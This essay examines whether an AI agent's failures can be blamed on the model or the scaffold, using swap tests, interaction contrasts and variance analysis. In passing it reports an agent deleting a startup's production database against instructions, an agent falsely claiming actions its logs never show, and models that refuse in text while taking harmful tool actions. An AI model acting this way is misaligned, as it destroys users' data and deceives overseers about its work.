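# When It Is Ill-Posed to Blame an AI Agent's Failure on the Model or the Scaffold

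## The question of whether the model or the scaffold failed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, file expenses and search records, often through dozens of actions. The model chooses each action from the text it receives. The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is everything the builder puts around the model: prompts, tools, permissions, memory, and the loop that runs it. When an agent fails, people ask whether the model or the scaffold was at fault. The answer is clear for some failures, but many happen only because that particular model was combined with that particular scaffold, and further investigation will not show that either one was the sole cause.

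The environment is the set of systems that an agent's actions reach, such as a network, a code repository or a customer database. A configuration is one particular model in one particular scaffold and environment, and only a whole configuration runs, succeeds or fails.

Writers draw these borders in different places. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts permissions and tool handling inside the harness and the state of the task outside it. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) adds a platform, the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, lists tools as a separate component alongside the model, harness and environment. The choice of definition can therefore change the verdict on the same failure. A badly designed expense-filing tool is a scaffold fault under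 the definition used here, but under Anthropic's it is a fault of neither the model nor the harness.

### One pass through the loop

A language model alone only writes text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". For example, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens when a user asks Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, to add a diagram to a project's README file.

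The scaffold first builds the context by joining general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on file and network permissions, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model receives only this text.

Next the model proposes an action, here a shell command that prints the README. The proposal is a random draw, so the same context can produce a different command on another call.

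The scaffold then checks permission and either runs the command, refuses it, or asks the user. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A destructive action the model proposes could therefore be blocked in one tool and allowed in another.

Then the tool runs and the environment changes or responds. This step can fail even when the model's proposal was good. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied bug reports from four open-source agent projects. In one case, a model wrote a commit message (a note that accompanies a code change) containing backticks. The scaffold passed it to the shell, which treated the words between the backticks as a command and dropped them from the message.

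Finally, the scaffold adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Joshi calls one such pass a "step" and the full series of steps until control returns to the user a "turn". Long turns produce more text than a model can take in, so scaffolds replace old history with a summary. In another report from the same study, the summary left out the files the agent had already edited, and the agent made a new plan as if it had just started.

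Both the model and the scaffold affect the outcome. Chen and colleagues counted what users saw after a model put unexpected values into a tool call. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, 11 of 12 such cases ended in a crash. In Google's Gemini-CLI, the most common result, in 13 of 29 cases, was a loop of failed retries, because that scaffold often returns the error to the model for another attempt.

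### Four reasons to want a culprit

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software startup. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch during routine work and deleted the data despite instructions against destructive commands. Jeremy Crane, who runs PocketOS, put more weight on the surrounding systems (TechSpot, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*), although ignoring such instructions sounds like a model failure. The hosting company, Railway, let one call erase a storage volume without confirmation. The backups were stored on the same volume, and the agent could use access tokens with broad permissions.

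Someone who blames the model and someone who blames the systems around it may agree on all the facts here but want the answer for different purposes.

An explanation of the deletion has to include the mismatch, the model's response, the tokens and the missing confirmation, because together they produced it. But for predicting failures at a company with a different host, Railway's missing confirmation step may be irrelevant, while the model's tendency to clear an obstacle by deleting things matters a great deal.

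Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* that changing the scaffold is often more practical than changing the model, which is expensive to retrain. An engineer therefore has good reason to try repairing the scaffold first, but the ease of changing it doesn't show that it caused the failure.

Customers and courts want to know which people or firms are responsible for the harm. Cursor, Anthropic, Railway and PocketOS can pay damages, unlike a scaffold, and their responsibility depends on what each promised or warned about as well as on what caused the harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, allows automated labels for minor failures but calls for a named person to decide whenever a label assigns organisational responsibility.

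In bug trackers, when nobody says why they are asking whether the model or the scaffold failed, a statement about where a fix would work is easily heard as a finding about fault. For example, one Codex user complained that the agent overwrote the user's own edits, and proposed that the scaffold check file versions before applying a patch. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Of the 255 reports that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, users pointed to the scaffold in 168. Developers merged a scaffold fix in 62, named the model in 39, and took part without settling where the fix belonged in 116. The user pointed to the scaffold and the developer to the model in only 19 reports.

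### Dispositions come with conditions

Prediction relies on dispositions, meaning how often a model does something in a given kind of context. A disposition differs from a capability, since a model may know how to do something dangerous but almost never do it.

A model is a function that takes a context *c* and returns a probability *P(y | c)* for each possible output *y*, so it has no probability of deleting a file until it is given a context. "This model deletes files" must therefore be shorthand for a claim about how often the model does so under particular conditions, though it sounds like a description of a fixed trait. For example, when a command fails for lack of credentials and a delete command is available, the model might delete files in 3 runs out of 100 (an invented figure). Because the scaffold assembles the context, changing the scaffold can change this rate while the model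 stays exactly the same.

Many safety tests overlook this question. They briefly describe a scenario, offer some answers, and treat the model's choice as a sign of how agents built on it will behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) objects that this inference depends on an assumption it calls scaffold-generalization, which is that a model's answers to descriptions carry over to its behaviour in real situations once it is placed in a scaffold. The paper identifies four differences that count against this assumption. First, a questionnaire states the morally relevant fact, whereas an agent may have to infer it from a large number of emails and files. Second, a questionnaire offers two or three options, whereas an agent composes long chains of tool calls that can each look harmless. Third, an agent gets feedback over many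 steps, so early mistakes lead to later ones. Fourth, the scaffold's planning prompts and memory change the processing that leads to the action.

The evidence mostly supports them. They cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried out the same requests inside a scaffold, though they call this evidence preliminary and the general question open. Later measurements are consistent with this. *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models the same 48 scenarios in two forms, once as an action to judge and once as a task to carry out with tools. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tool runs by asking. The two settings differ in several ways, so the drop can't be attributed to any one difference.

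A model's words and actions can conflict even within one reply. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which models had made substantive tool calls, and an automated judge found a harmful action alongside a written refusal or objection in 8.6% of them. The rate was about 50% for Llama-4-Scout and 1% for Sabiazinho-4. *Mind the GAP* (2026) also found that safe text does not guarantee safe tool calls. A questionnaire measures a model's disposition to answer questionnaires, which may not match how it acts.

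Dispositions are still useful, because some hold up well across scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues ran the model DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview in four scaffolds on four sets of tasks, and in each scaffold it finished 91% to 94% of its runs cleanly, whether or not it had solved the task. Scaffolds have tendencies too. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the scaffold Goose stopped cleanly when stuck, whichever model it ran, while OpenHands-SDK tended to accept plausible but wrong solutions. A claim about a model or a scaffold is sound as long as it states which scaffolds or models it holds for.

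### One failed run and a failure rate

A failure rate is a property of a configuration and cannot be determined from a single run. A hypothetical refund agent might issue wrong refunds in 1% of its runs in one configuration and 40% in another, but the log of one wrong refund could look the same in both. Investigators also examine runs because they failed, and even a configuration with a 1% failure rate will produce about a hundred failures in ten thousand runs.

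Zhang and colleagues ran every configuration four times on each task. With the model MiniMax M3 in the scaffold OpenCode, on 45 programming tasks, the average success rate was 62.8%, but 82.2% of the tasks were solved at least once. Of the 180 runs, 67 failed, and 35 of those failures were on tasks that the same configuration solved in another run. For those 35, it is false that the model cannot do the task or that the scaffold prevents it. We can only say how often the configuration fails and what happened to go differently in the failed run.

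Explaining a failure rate and explaining a single failure require different evidence. Someone can show that a missing approval step raises the rate of wrong refunds without showing that it made the difference to a particular wrong refund.

### What "ill-posed" means

A question is ill-posed if it has no answer, has several equally good answers, or has an answer that depends on an unstated choice. "Was it the model or the scaffold?" can be ill-posed in each of these ways, and reports in Chen and colleagues' collection illustrate all three.

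The question of whether the model or the scaffold failed has no answer if it asks which one caused the failure alone and neither did. For example, a Codex agent started a helper agent. The scaffold copied the parent's history into the helper's context and added a note telling the helper to treat the next message as its own task. The helper's model ignored the note, continued as though it were the parent, and started helpers of its own, which did the same. The copied history would have been harmless if the model had followed the note, and ignoring the note would have done little harm without the copied history.

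The question of whether the model or the scaffold failed has more than one answer if it means which component could have prevented the failure. In a report from CrewAI, another toolkit for building agents, a model called a tool but left out the name of the colleague to consult. The scaffold filled the gap with an empty value and ran the tool, which broke. Either component could have prevented this, the model by including the name or the scaffold by rejecting the incomplete call.

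The unstated choice is usually the reference configuration, the alternative to which someone compares the failing one. For example, a LangChain user plugged in a small model, Flan-T5-XL, which replied in ordinary conversational text. The parser, the code that extracts actions from the model's reply, expected special markers and crashed. Someone who compares this setup with one whose model writes the markers will tend to blame Flan-T5-XL, while someone who compares it with one whose parser accepts plain text will tend to blame the parser. Benchmark scores raise the same problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, observe that people read one score as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress, or a property of the whole agent, and that only the last reading is well-defined.

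An ill-posed question, unlike one that is merely hard to answer, would remain open even with a complete log and unlimited reruns. In another Codex report, the agent said it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected network traffic. The final message gave no clue whether this was true, but the question had a definite answer, because the scaffold's log contained no such tool calls. Silent errors of this sort, which raise no warning, made up 108 of the 255 reports. The evaluation can also mislead, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises ruling out the evaluator and the execution environment before faulting an agent.

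Every action an agent takes passes through both the model and the scaffold, so both contribute to every failure, even when one is clearly at fault. Joint contribution is therefore not enough to make the question of blame ill-posed.

### Two cases with a plain answer

Suppose a scaffold's parser cuts every file name at the first space. Any model, however good, will get the wrong file or none when it asks for a file with a space in its name. The model contributed to the failure by writing the name, but that does not matter for any of the four purposes. The parser's behavior explains the failure, and we can use it to predict the next one. The parser is also what needs fixing, and its builder is the one to ask about the failure.

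Something close to this happened in early 2026, when users complained that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the company's products built around the model, and found that the API, through which developers call the model directly, was unaffected. Willison (2026), a software developer, singled out one of the three. Anthropic had meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

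Failures that do not depend on any specific reply from a model are common, at least in bug trackers. They account for 2,782 of the 3,037 reports that Chen and colleagues labelled by hand. That proportion is weak evidence about agents in general, because people who file reports with a scaffold's developers have mostly run into scaffold bugs.

In the opposite case, the failure comes from the model's false belief. Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for a change in tax law and gives that year in a chat window, an accounting agent and a research agent, though none of their prompts or tools mentions it. A builder could hide the error by connecting the agent to a tax database, and that might well be the easiest repair, but the error would still have come from the model. In both cases, the failure stays with one component whatever it is paired with. The usual way to check for this is a swap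 test, which replaces one component, keeps the rest, and checks whether the failure goes away.

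## Swapping one component at a time

A swap test looks for a but-for cause, one without which the failure would not have happened. If an engineer replaces only the model and the failure stops, the old model was a but-for cause of it. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) similarly defines a cause of disease as an event, condition or characteristic without which the disease would not have occurred when it did, "given that other conditions are fixed". For an agent, the other conditions include the rest of the configuration, and the result of a swap can depend heavily on them.

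### The refund agent

Suppose a shop runs an agent that reads customers' complaints and issues refunds. The shop can choose between a cautious model, which checks the order first, and an eager model, which tends to give customers what they ask for. It can also choose between a scaffold that requires a member of staff to approve each refund and one that pays immediately. The table gives the percentage of runs that end in a wrong refund, using made-up numbers.

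| | Approval required | No approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 1% | 3% |
| Eager model | 2% | 40% |

The shop is using the eager model without approval, and 40% of runs go wrong. One engineer suspects the model, swaps in the cautious one, and sees the rate fall to 3%. A colleague suspects the scaffold, keeps the eager model, turns approval on, and sees the rate fall from 40% to 2%. The model swap removed 37 points and the scaffold swap removed 38, so each engineer has good evidence that they found the cause. But the two reductions add up to 75 points, and the worst configuration is only 39 points worse than the best.

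The engineers have counted many of the same failures twice. On the simplest reading of the table, out of every 100 runs, 1 fails whatever the shop does, 1 fails because the model is eager, 2 fail because nobody approves refunds, and 36 fail only because both are true. Either swap prevents those 36, which are conjunctive failures, meaning they need two or more conditions at once.

Rothman and Greenland give a similar example with hypothetical cancer rates. Per 100,000 person-years, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among drinkers, 4 among smokers and 12 among people who do both. Smoking accounts for 9 of those 12 cases and drinking for 8, or 75% and 67%. They note that such percentages can add up to any total because one case can have many causes. They also describe a dispute from the 1970s, when government scientists proposed that workplace exposures caused as much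 as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet and alcohol and objected that too little remained for workplace exposures. It would be the same mistake to conclude that, in the shop, the scaffold can account for at most 3 of the 40 points because the model accounts for 37.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in several scaffolds and found a conjunctive failure. The model Kimi K3 often sent an edit command without the text to insert, and the scaffold OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures. OpenHands ended 55 runs under this rule, 48 of them while Kimi was repeating a malformed edit. On one task, Kimi had finished designing its repair but sent the same broken edit four times, and the run ended before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds, PI and openJiuwen. Another model in OpenHands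 would probably have avoided this failure too, since at most 7 of the 55 stopped runs had a cause other than Kimi's faulty edits.

### Starting from the safe configuration

If the shop instead began with the cautious model and required approval, installing the eager model would raise the rate from 1% to 2%, and dropping approval would raise it from 1% to 3%. The same two changes now add 1 and 2 points instead of 37 and 38. A careful shop that tried each change separately before making both could conclude that each was nearly harmless.

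The order of the changes matters for the same reason. If the shop drops approval first and installs the eager model later, the model seems to add 37 points. If it installs the model first, dropping approval seems to add 38. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes the same pattern in a single run where two steps cause a failure only together. Each step looks either fully responsible or irrelevant, depending on how the investigator treats the other. Some methods split the credit by averaging over the possible orders, but the average does not predict what either swap will do in a particular configuration.

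A number called the interaction contrast measures how far the effect of one change depends on the other. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, define it as

*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀

where *p* is the probability of the bad outcome and the two subscripts record whether each of two factors is present. For the shop, let the first subscript be 1 for the eager model and the second be 1 for missing approval. The contrast is 40 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 36 points.

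The 36-point contrast can be read in two equivalent ways. If the separate effects added up, the worst configuration would fail in 1 + 1 + 2 = 4% of runs, but it fails in 40%, which is 36 points higher. The eager model also adds 37 points to the failure rate without approval and 1 point with it, a difference of 36. When the contrast is zero, swapping the model changes the failure rate by the same number of points in either scaffold, and swapping the scaffold changes it by the same number with either model.

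Calculating the contrast takes all four rates, and the two engineers have only three, because neither has tried the cautious model with approval. They can still tell that their findings overlap, because if the reductions of 37 and 38 points were independent, making both changes would bring a 40% failure rate down to −35%. Pearce and Greenland (2023) make this argument in *On causal and preventive interdependence* with an example where removing smoking would prevent 30 of 35 lung cancers and removing asbestos would prevent 25. Whenever the reductions from two separate swaps add up to more than the total number of failures, some failures must have needed both components.

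### Failures that neither swap removes

Suppose that another fictional shop has a model that ignores the refund policy and accepts late returns, and a scaffold that supplies an outdated policy that allows them. The rate of wrong refunds is 1% with neither fault, 40% with the faulty model alone, 40% with the outdated policy alone and 41% with both. The failures that occur with both faults are overdetermined, meaning that each of two or more conditions was enough to cause them.

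Replacing the model alone lowers the rate here from 41% to 40%, because the new model follows the wrong policy. Correcting the policy alone also lowers it to 40%, because the old model ignores the correction. An engineer who tests one repair at a time, and undoes any change that doesn't noticeably help, will discard both correct repairs. Making both would lower the rate to 1%. The interaction contrast is 41 − 40 − 40 + 1 = −38, and the negative sign means that the two faults together raise the rate by less than the sum of their separate effects.

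Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, never shortens the conversation history. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 attempts ended because the history outgrew the model's context limit. The other two scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, do shorten the history, yet they failed most of the same tasks, even though anyone reading the mini-SWE-agent logs would naturally blame the scaffold for those failures.

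A contrast can also be zero when individual failures depend on both factors. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one who falls ill after either of two exposures and one who falls ill only after both. Either exposure alone makes half the group ill, and both together make everyone ill. The effects add up exactly, so the contrast is zero, even though the second person's illness needed both exposures. The same rates would arise if each person were sensitive to a different exposure and neither needed both.

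If neither fault ever prevents a failure, the contrast equals the number of conjunctive failures minus the number of overdetermined ones. The refund agent's contrast is 36, so at least 36 of every 100 runs are conjunctive failures. The eager model alone adds only 1 point, so at most 1 run in 100 is overdetermined and at most 37 are conjunctive failures. A contrast near zero is compatible with many failures of each kind.

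### Percentage points and ratios

Whether two components interact can also depend on whether their effects are measured as differences or ratios. Suppose the refund agent's rates were 1% with neither fault, 4% with only the eager model, 5% with only approval missing, and 20% with both. Separately, the faults add 3 and 4 percentage points, but together they add 19, which is 12 more than the sum, so they interact when measured as differences. They don't interact when measured as ratios, because the eager model multiplies the rate by four and missing approval multiplies it by five, whether or not the other fault is present.

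VanderWeele and Knol show that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. For that reason, they call the bare statement that an interaction exists "relatively uninteresting". The direction of the interaction can also depend on the scale. In lung cancer data they quote, the risk is 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. The joint risk is about 3 points higher than if the separate effects added, but about a fifth lower than if they multiplied.

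Which scale to use depends on the decision. Suppose the shop runs both models without approval and has enough staff to check the refunds of only one. Approval divides the failure rate by five for both models, so the ratios don't help the shop choose. In absolute terms, approval would prevent 4 wrong refunds per 100 runs with the cautious model and 16 with the eager one, so the staff should check the eager model's refunds. VanderWeele and Knol recommend always looking at differences for this kind of choice. For prediction, a steady ratio may be more useful. If the eager model quadrupled the failure rate in every scaffold, a builder could estimate the eager model's rate in a new scaffold by testing only the cautious model there.

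Whether ratios show an interaction also depends on whether one counts failures or successes. The same four rates, written as successes, are 99%, 96%, 95% and 80%. If the two faults multiplied the success rate independently, about 92% of runs would succeed with both present, but only 80% do. The faults therefore interact when measured by success ratios, although they do not when measured by failure ratios. The original refund agent does not have this problem, because its rates interact on all of these measures. For example, its separate failure ratios of two and three would predict a 6% failure rate, far below 40%.

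### The configuration to compare with

The result of a swap test depends on the replacement. If the shop can only replace its eager model with another eager model, the rate will stay near 40% and the swap won't show that the model matters.

Rothman and Greenland illustrate the general problem with yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees yellow shanks in only one of them, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white corn, and concludes that the trait is caused by diet. Both farmers observed correctly, and in both flocks the trait requires the susceptible strain's genes and yellow corn.

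Companies can be in the same position as the farmers. A company that runs many models in one scaffold that doesn't require approval will find that only the eager model sends many wrong refunds, so it will blame the model. A company that uses the eager model everywhere but requires approval in only some branches will blame the scaffold. Collecting more data of the same kind would not change either company's mind.

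Published measurements also depend on which models and scaffolds are compared. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds and calculated how far each pairing's score was from the score predicted by its model's average and its scaffold's average. The model GLM-5.3-Flash in the scaffold Goose scored 4.62 points above its prediction. Leaving a different model, Qwen3.8, out of the calculation reduced that difference to 1.92 points, although the pairing itself was the same.

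A neutral starting point for comparison would help. Smoking has one, because people can not smoke. Models and scaffolds are more like categories such as gender, which Pearce and Greenland observe have no "correct" reference group. A model without any scaffold only writes text, so it would send no refunds, right or wrong. *JoMoHa* (2026), which improves a model and its scaffold together, reports a condition with no harness, but that condition removes only the part of the scaffold that the method learns and keeps the basic program that carries out actions. In practice, measuring what a scaffold contributes means comparing it with another scaffold, usually a simpler one.

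### What a real swap changes

Each swap in the refund example changes only one thing, but real swaps rarely do. The cautious model might also write shorter replies, or read order records and format tool calls differently. If wrong refunds stop after the swap, the engineer has learned that some difference between the two models matters, but not whether that difference is caution.

Scaffolds also come as bundles of design choices, so Zhang and colleagues compare complete agents. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, made a much cleaner swap by keeping the model weights and scaffold program the same and changing one package of settings. With a small context limit, the number of bugs the agent fully repaired rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. But the package did several things: it shortened old tool results, warned the model when it repeated itself, and guarded against certain faulty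 commands. Lewis says the comparison measures the package as a whole, not any one of these rules.

Most published comparisons are less careful. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, reviewed 325 experiments with coding agents. Of the 226 that compared scaffolds or their settings, 35 never changed the scaffold alone, and 115 included at least one comparison in which the model changed too. Only 15 of the 325 gave the exact version of every scaffold they used. One popular scaffold, Claude Code, has 185 documented settings, so two experiments with "the same scaffold" may have run quite different programs. The parts of a scaffold can also interact. Baltes and Treude cite work by Lin and colleagues, in which an agent solved more hard tasks with changes to its memory alone than with changes to its memory, tools, prompt and middleware together.

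How an evaluator connects a scaffold to a benchmark can affect the score more than the choice of scaffold does. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who had used the minimal adapter and then swapped scaffolds would have measured mostly the adapter's effect.

Developers also fit models and scaffolds to each other. Chen and colleagues found 39 reports of replies in the wrong format for LangChain and CrewAI, which people use with many different models, but only 10 for Codex and Gemini-CLI. They suggest this may be because OpenAI and Google designed those two scaffolds and their default models around similar formats. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) concludes that no set of tools is best for every model and recommends adapting the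 tools to what each model family learned in training. Swapping one component can therefore break up a well-matched pair, and the result then reflects the poor fit as well as the quality of the new component.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) measures how changing the scaffold affects agents that operate web pages. One new scaffold let the model send several clicks at once. This slightly raised the best score any model could reach, but the existing model used the new action so badly that its score fell. After further training with the new scaffold, the model did better than it had with the old one. A swap test before that training would have made the better scaffold look worse.

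Continued training can also make an old scaffold unsuitable. *JoMoHa* tests one learned scaffold with earlier and later versions of a model on simulated household tasks. The later version finished one task in 14 turns without the scaffold, but reached the 50-turn limit with it because the scaffold failed to update its record of progress. Removing the scaffold did not fully solve the problem, because the later model had also become worse at the tasks. Its success rate without the scaffold was 48.0%, compared with 82.5% for the earlier model.

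### When one swap is enough

Engineers often find a fault by swapping one component at a time. This test gives a single answer when the model and scaffold interact little, the people asking agree on the reference configuration, and the effect of the swap holds across the versions of the other component that they care about.

Suppose the refund agent's rates were 1% for the cautious model with approval, 2% for the eager model with approval, 39% for the cautious model without approval and 40% for the eager model without it. Starting from the eager model without approval, adding approval lowers the rate from 40% to 2%, while switching to the cautious model lowers it only to 39%. Starting from the cautious model with approval, removing approval adds 38 points, while switching to the eager model adds 1. The contrast is zero, and the missing approval is to blame.

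Liu and Han's results suggest that interaction is often small when capable models run in well-made scaffolds. They compared swaps with reruns, in which only the random draws change. At the median, a rerun and a scaffold swap each changed the outcome on 13% of 45 hard tasks, while a model swap changed it on 26%. So if an agent with a mainstream scaffold cannot solve a programming task, another mainstream scaffold will probably not help much, though another model might.

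They also found exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it does not ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. These results cover only programming success in three finished products. Removing an approval step is a bigger change than swapping one finished product for another, so the small differences here are weak evidence about how a refund agent would behave without that step.

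A shared reference is easiest to find when a component has a clear job. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that use a computer's mouse and keyboard, compared what models asked for with what their scaffolds did. When a Gemini model asked to scroll down, its scaffold scrolled up. The scrolling test failed all six times before the researchers corrected the scaffold, and passed all six times afterwards. The right comparison is clear here because a command to scroll down should scroll down whichever model sends it. The same check can also rule out the scaffold as the cause. When a model described a triple-click but sent a double-click, the researchers classed that as a model error.

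Some scaffold effects hold across more than one model, though they could still disappear with models that nobody has tried. Lewis ran the same package of settings, unchanged, on three further models, and both measures of success rose on all three. *HarnessCompass* (2026) took a scaffold that an automatic process had improved using GPT-5.4 and ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate rose from 70.0% with the basic scaffold to 73.8%.

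An average over models is a poor substitute for this check. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds scored between 87.3% and 92.1%. But qwen3.8-flash-next got 93.6% of cases right in a scaffold that included a reviewer and 82.1% in one where the model had to search for the bank's policy. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the scaffold made no detectable difference. A bank that tested only deepseek-v4.1-flash could wrongly conclude that the choice of scaffold did not matter for other models either.

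Even when all these conditions hold, the results of a swap can be misleading by chance. The original refund agent sends no wrong refund in 60% of its runs, so a single clean run after a swap is weak evidence of a repair. Ten clean runs in a row would be good evidence, because the original agent would produce them only about six times in a thousand. Small differences between low failure rates are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate, the shop would need roughly 2,300 runs of each configuration.

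Liu and Han found that a difference between scaffolds can appear in one run and not in another. In one run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the next, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap, but the difference was not significant when both runs were combined. An interaction is even harder to establish, because the contrast combines the uncertainty of four rates. *The Harness Is the Model* found only suggestive evidence that scaffold effects differ between models (p = 0.07), with 156 cases for every pairing.

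## Experiments that vary models and scaffolds together

Together, the two engineers at the refund shop had only three of the four failure rates. A factorial experiment supplies all four by running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, preferably several times. An evaluator can then see whether a scaffold that helps one model also helps the others. Many evaluators also divide the variation in the results into parts associated with the models, the scaffolds and particular pairings. Their answers differ enormously, even on the same collection of coding problems, where one group found nearly all the variation associated with the scaffolds and another found nearly all of it associated with the models.

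Leaderboards are a poor substitute for these experiments. Liu and Han point out that leaderboards mix scaffolds, so a ranking of models also reflects the scaffolds submitters chose. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the sources of variation in benchmark scores, but it has less evidence about model–scaffold pairs than about models, because a given model appears on many more benchmarks than a given pair does.

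### Splitting the refund agent's failure rate

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. The refund agent's four failure rates have a mean of 11.5% and a variance of 271.25. To divide that figure up, statisticians write each result as a sum, here in the notation of Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of medical agents:

*y* = *μ* + *α* + *β* + *γ* + *ε*

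Here *μ* is the overall mean, *α* is the model's average minus *μ*, and *β* is the scaffold's average minus *μ*. The interaction, *γ*, is a model-scaffold pair's average minus the sum of the first three terms. The noise, *ε*, is the result of one run (or one batch of runs) minus its pair's average.

The cautious model averages 2% and the eager model 21%, so *α* is −9.5 for the cautious model and +9.5 for the eager one. The scaffolds average 1.5% with approval and 21.5% without, so *β* is −10 with approval and +10 without. For the eager model without approval, the overall mean of 11.5%, *α* and *β* add up to 31%. The actual rate is 40%, so *γ* is 9 points.

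| | Rate | *μ* | Model *α* | Scaffold *β* | Interaction *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model, approval | 1% | 11.5 | −9.5 | −10 | +9 |
| Eager model, approval | 2% | 11.5 | +9.5 | −10 | −9 |
| Cautious model, no approval | 3% | 11.5 | −9.5 | +10 | −9 |
| Eager model, no approval | 40% | 11.5 | +9.5 | +10 | +9 |

Squaring the last three columns gives 90.25 for the model, 100 for the scaffold and 81 for the interaction, which sum to 271.25. The model therefore accounts for 33% of the variance, the scaffold for 37% and the interaction for 30%. The example has no noise term because its rates are stipulated.

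Real experiments have noise, and its share of the variance depends on whether the evaluator analyses averages or single runs. A single run either ends in a wrong refund or doesn't, so most of the variation between single runs is luck. If the shop split the variance of single runs, the same four rates would give 9% to the model, 10% to the scaffold, 8% to the interaction and 73% to noise. Both splits are correct, but a 37% share from averages isn't comparable with a 10% share from single runs.

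### Lewontin's objection

Now suppose the evaluator compares two scaffolds that pay refunds immediately, without approval, one of which also emails a receipt. In both scaffolds, the cautious model sends wrong refunds in 3% of runs and the eager model in 40%. The model accounts for all of the variance in the four rates. The eager model has not changed, and its extra failures still depend on the missing approval step, but the experiment never varied that step. If the evaluator instead compared two equally eager models, using one scaffold with approval and one without, the scaffold would account for all of the variance.

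The general argument comes from genetics. Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) separates two questions that people tend to confuse. The first is which of two alternative causes produced an outcome. It can have a definite answer, as with the scaffold whose parser cuts file names at the first space. The second is how much each of several causes contributed when they acted together. Lewontin's example is two men building a wall. If both are bricklayers, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one of them only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would not show who contributed more.

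Nobody can say how many inches of one man's height come from his genes. Analysis of variance seems to avoid this problem by estimating how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin objects that this estimate describes only that population, with its present mix of genes and environments. People nevertheless use it to judge whether an intervention would work. Even if a trait has a heritability of 1.0, meaning that genetic differences account for all of the variation, a simple change in the environment could still transform it.

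The refund agent's split also depends on the mix of runs. The 33/37/30 split weights the four configurations equally. If nine runs in ten went through the scaffold with approval, the model's share would fall to about 8%, the scaffold's would rise to 51% and the interaction's to 41%, even though all four failure rates would be unchanged.

Lewontin also warns against reading a factor's share as the amount of variance that would disappear if that factor were fixed. If the shop standardises on the scaffold with approval, the variance drops from 271 to 0.25. Standardising on the one without approval raises it to 342, because the two models differ most with that scaffold.

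Lewontin instead wants to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The shop's four failure rates are such a table. The shop can use them to work out the effect of any change it is considering, whereas it can't even determine from the three shares whether approval raises or lowers the number of wrong refunds.

The one exception is when the interaction is zero, as in the shop where missing approval adds 38 points for both models. The effect of a change then doesn't depend on the mix. But Lewontin cautions that a small interaction within a narrow range of conditions is weak evidence of additivity elsewhere. The two scaffolds without approval are an example, since their interaction is exactly zero.

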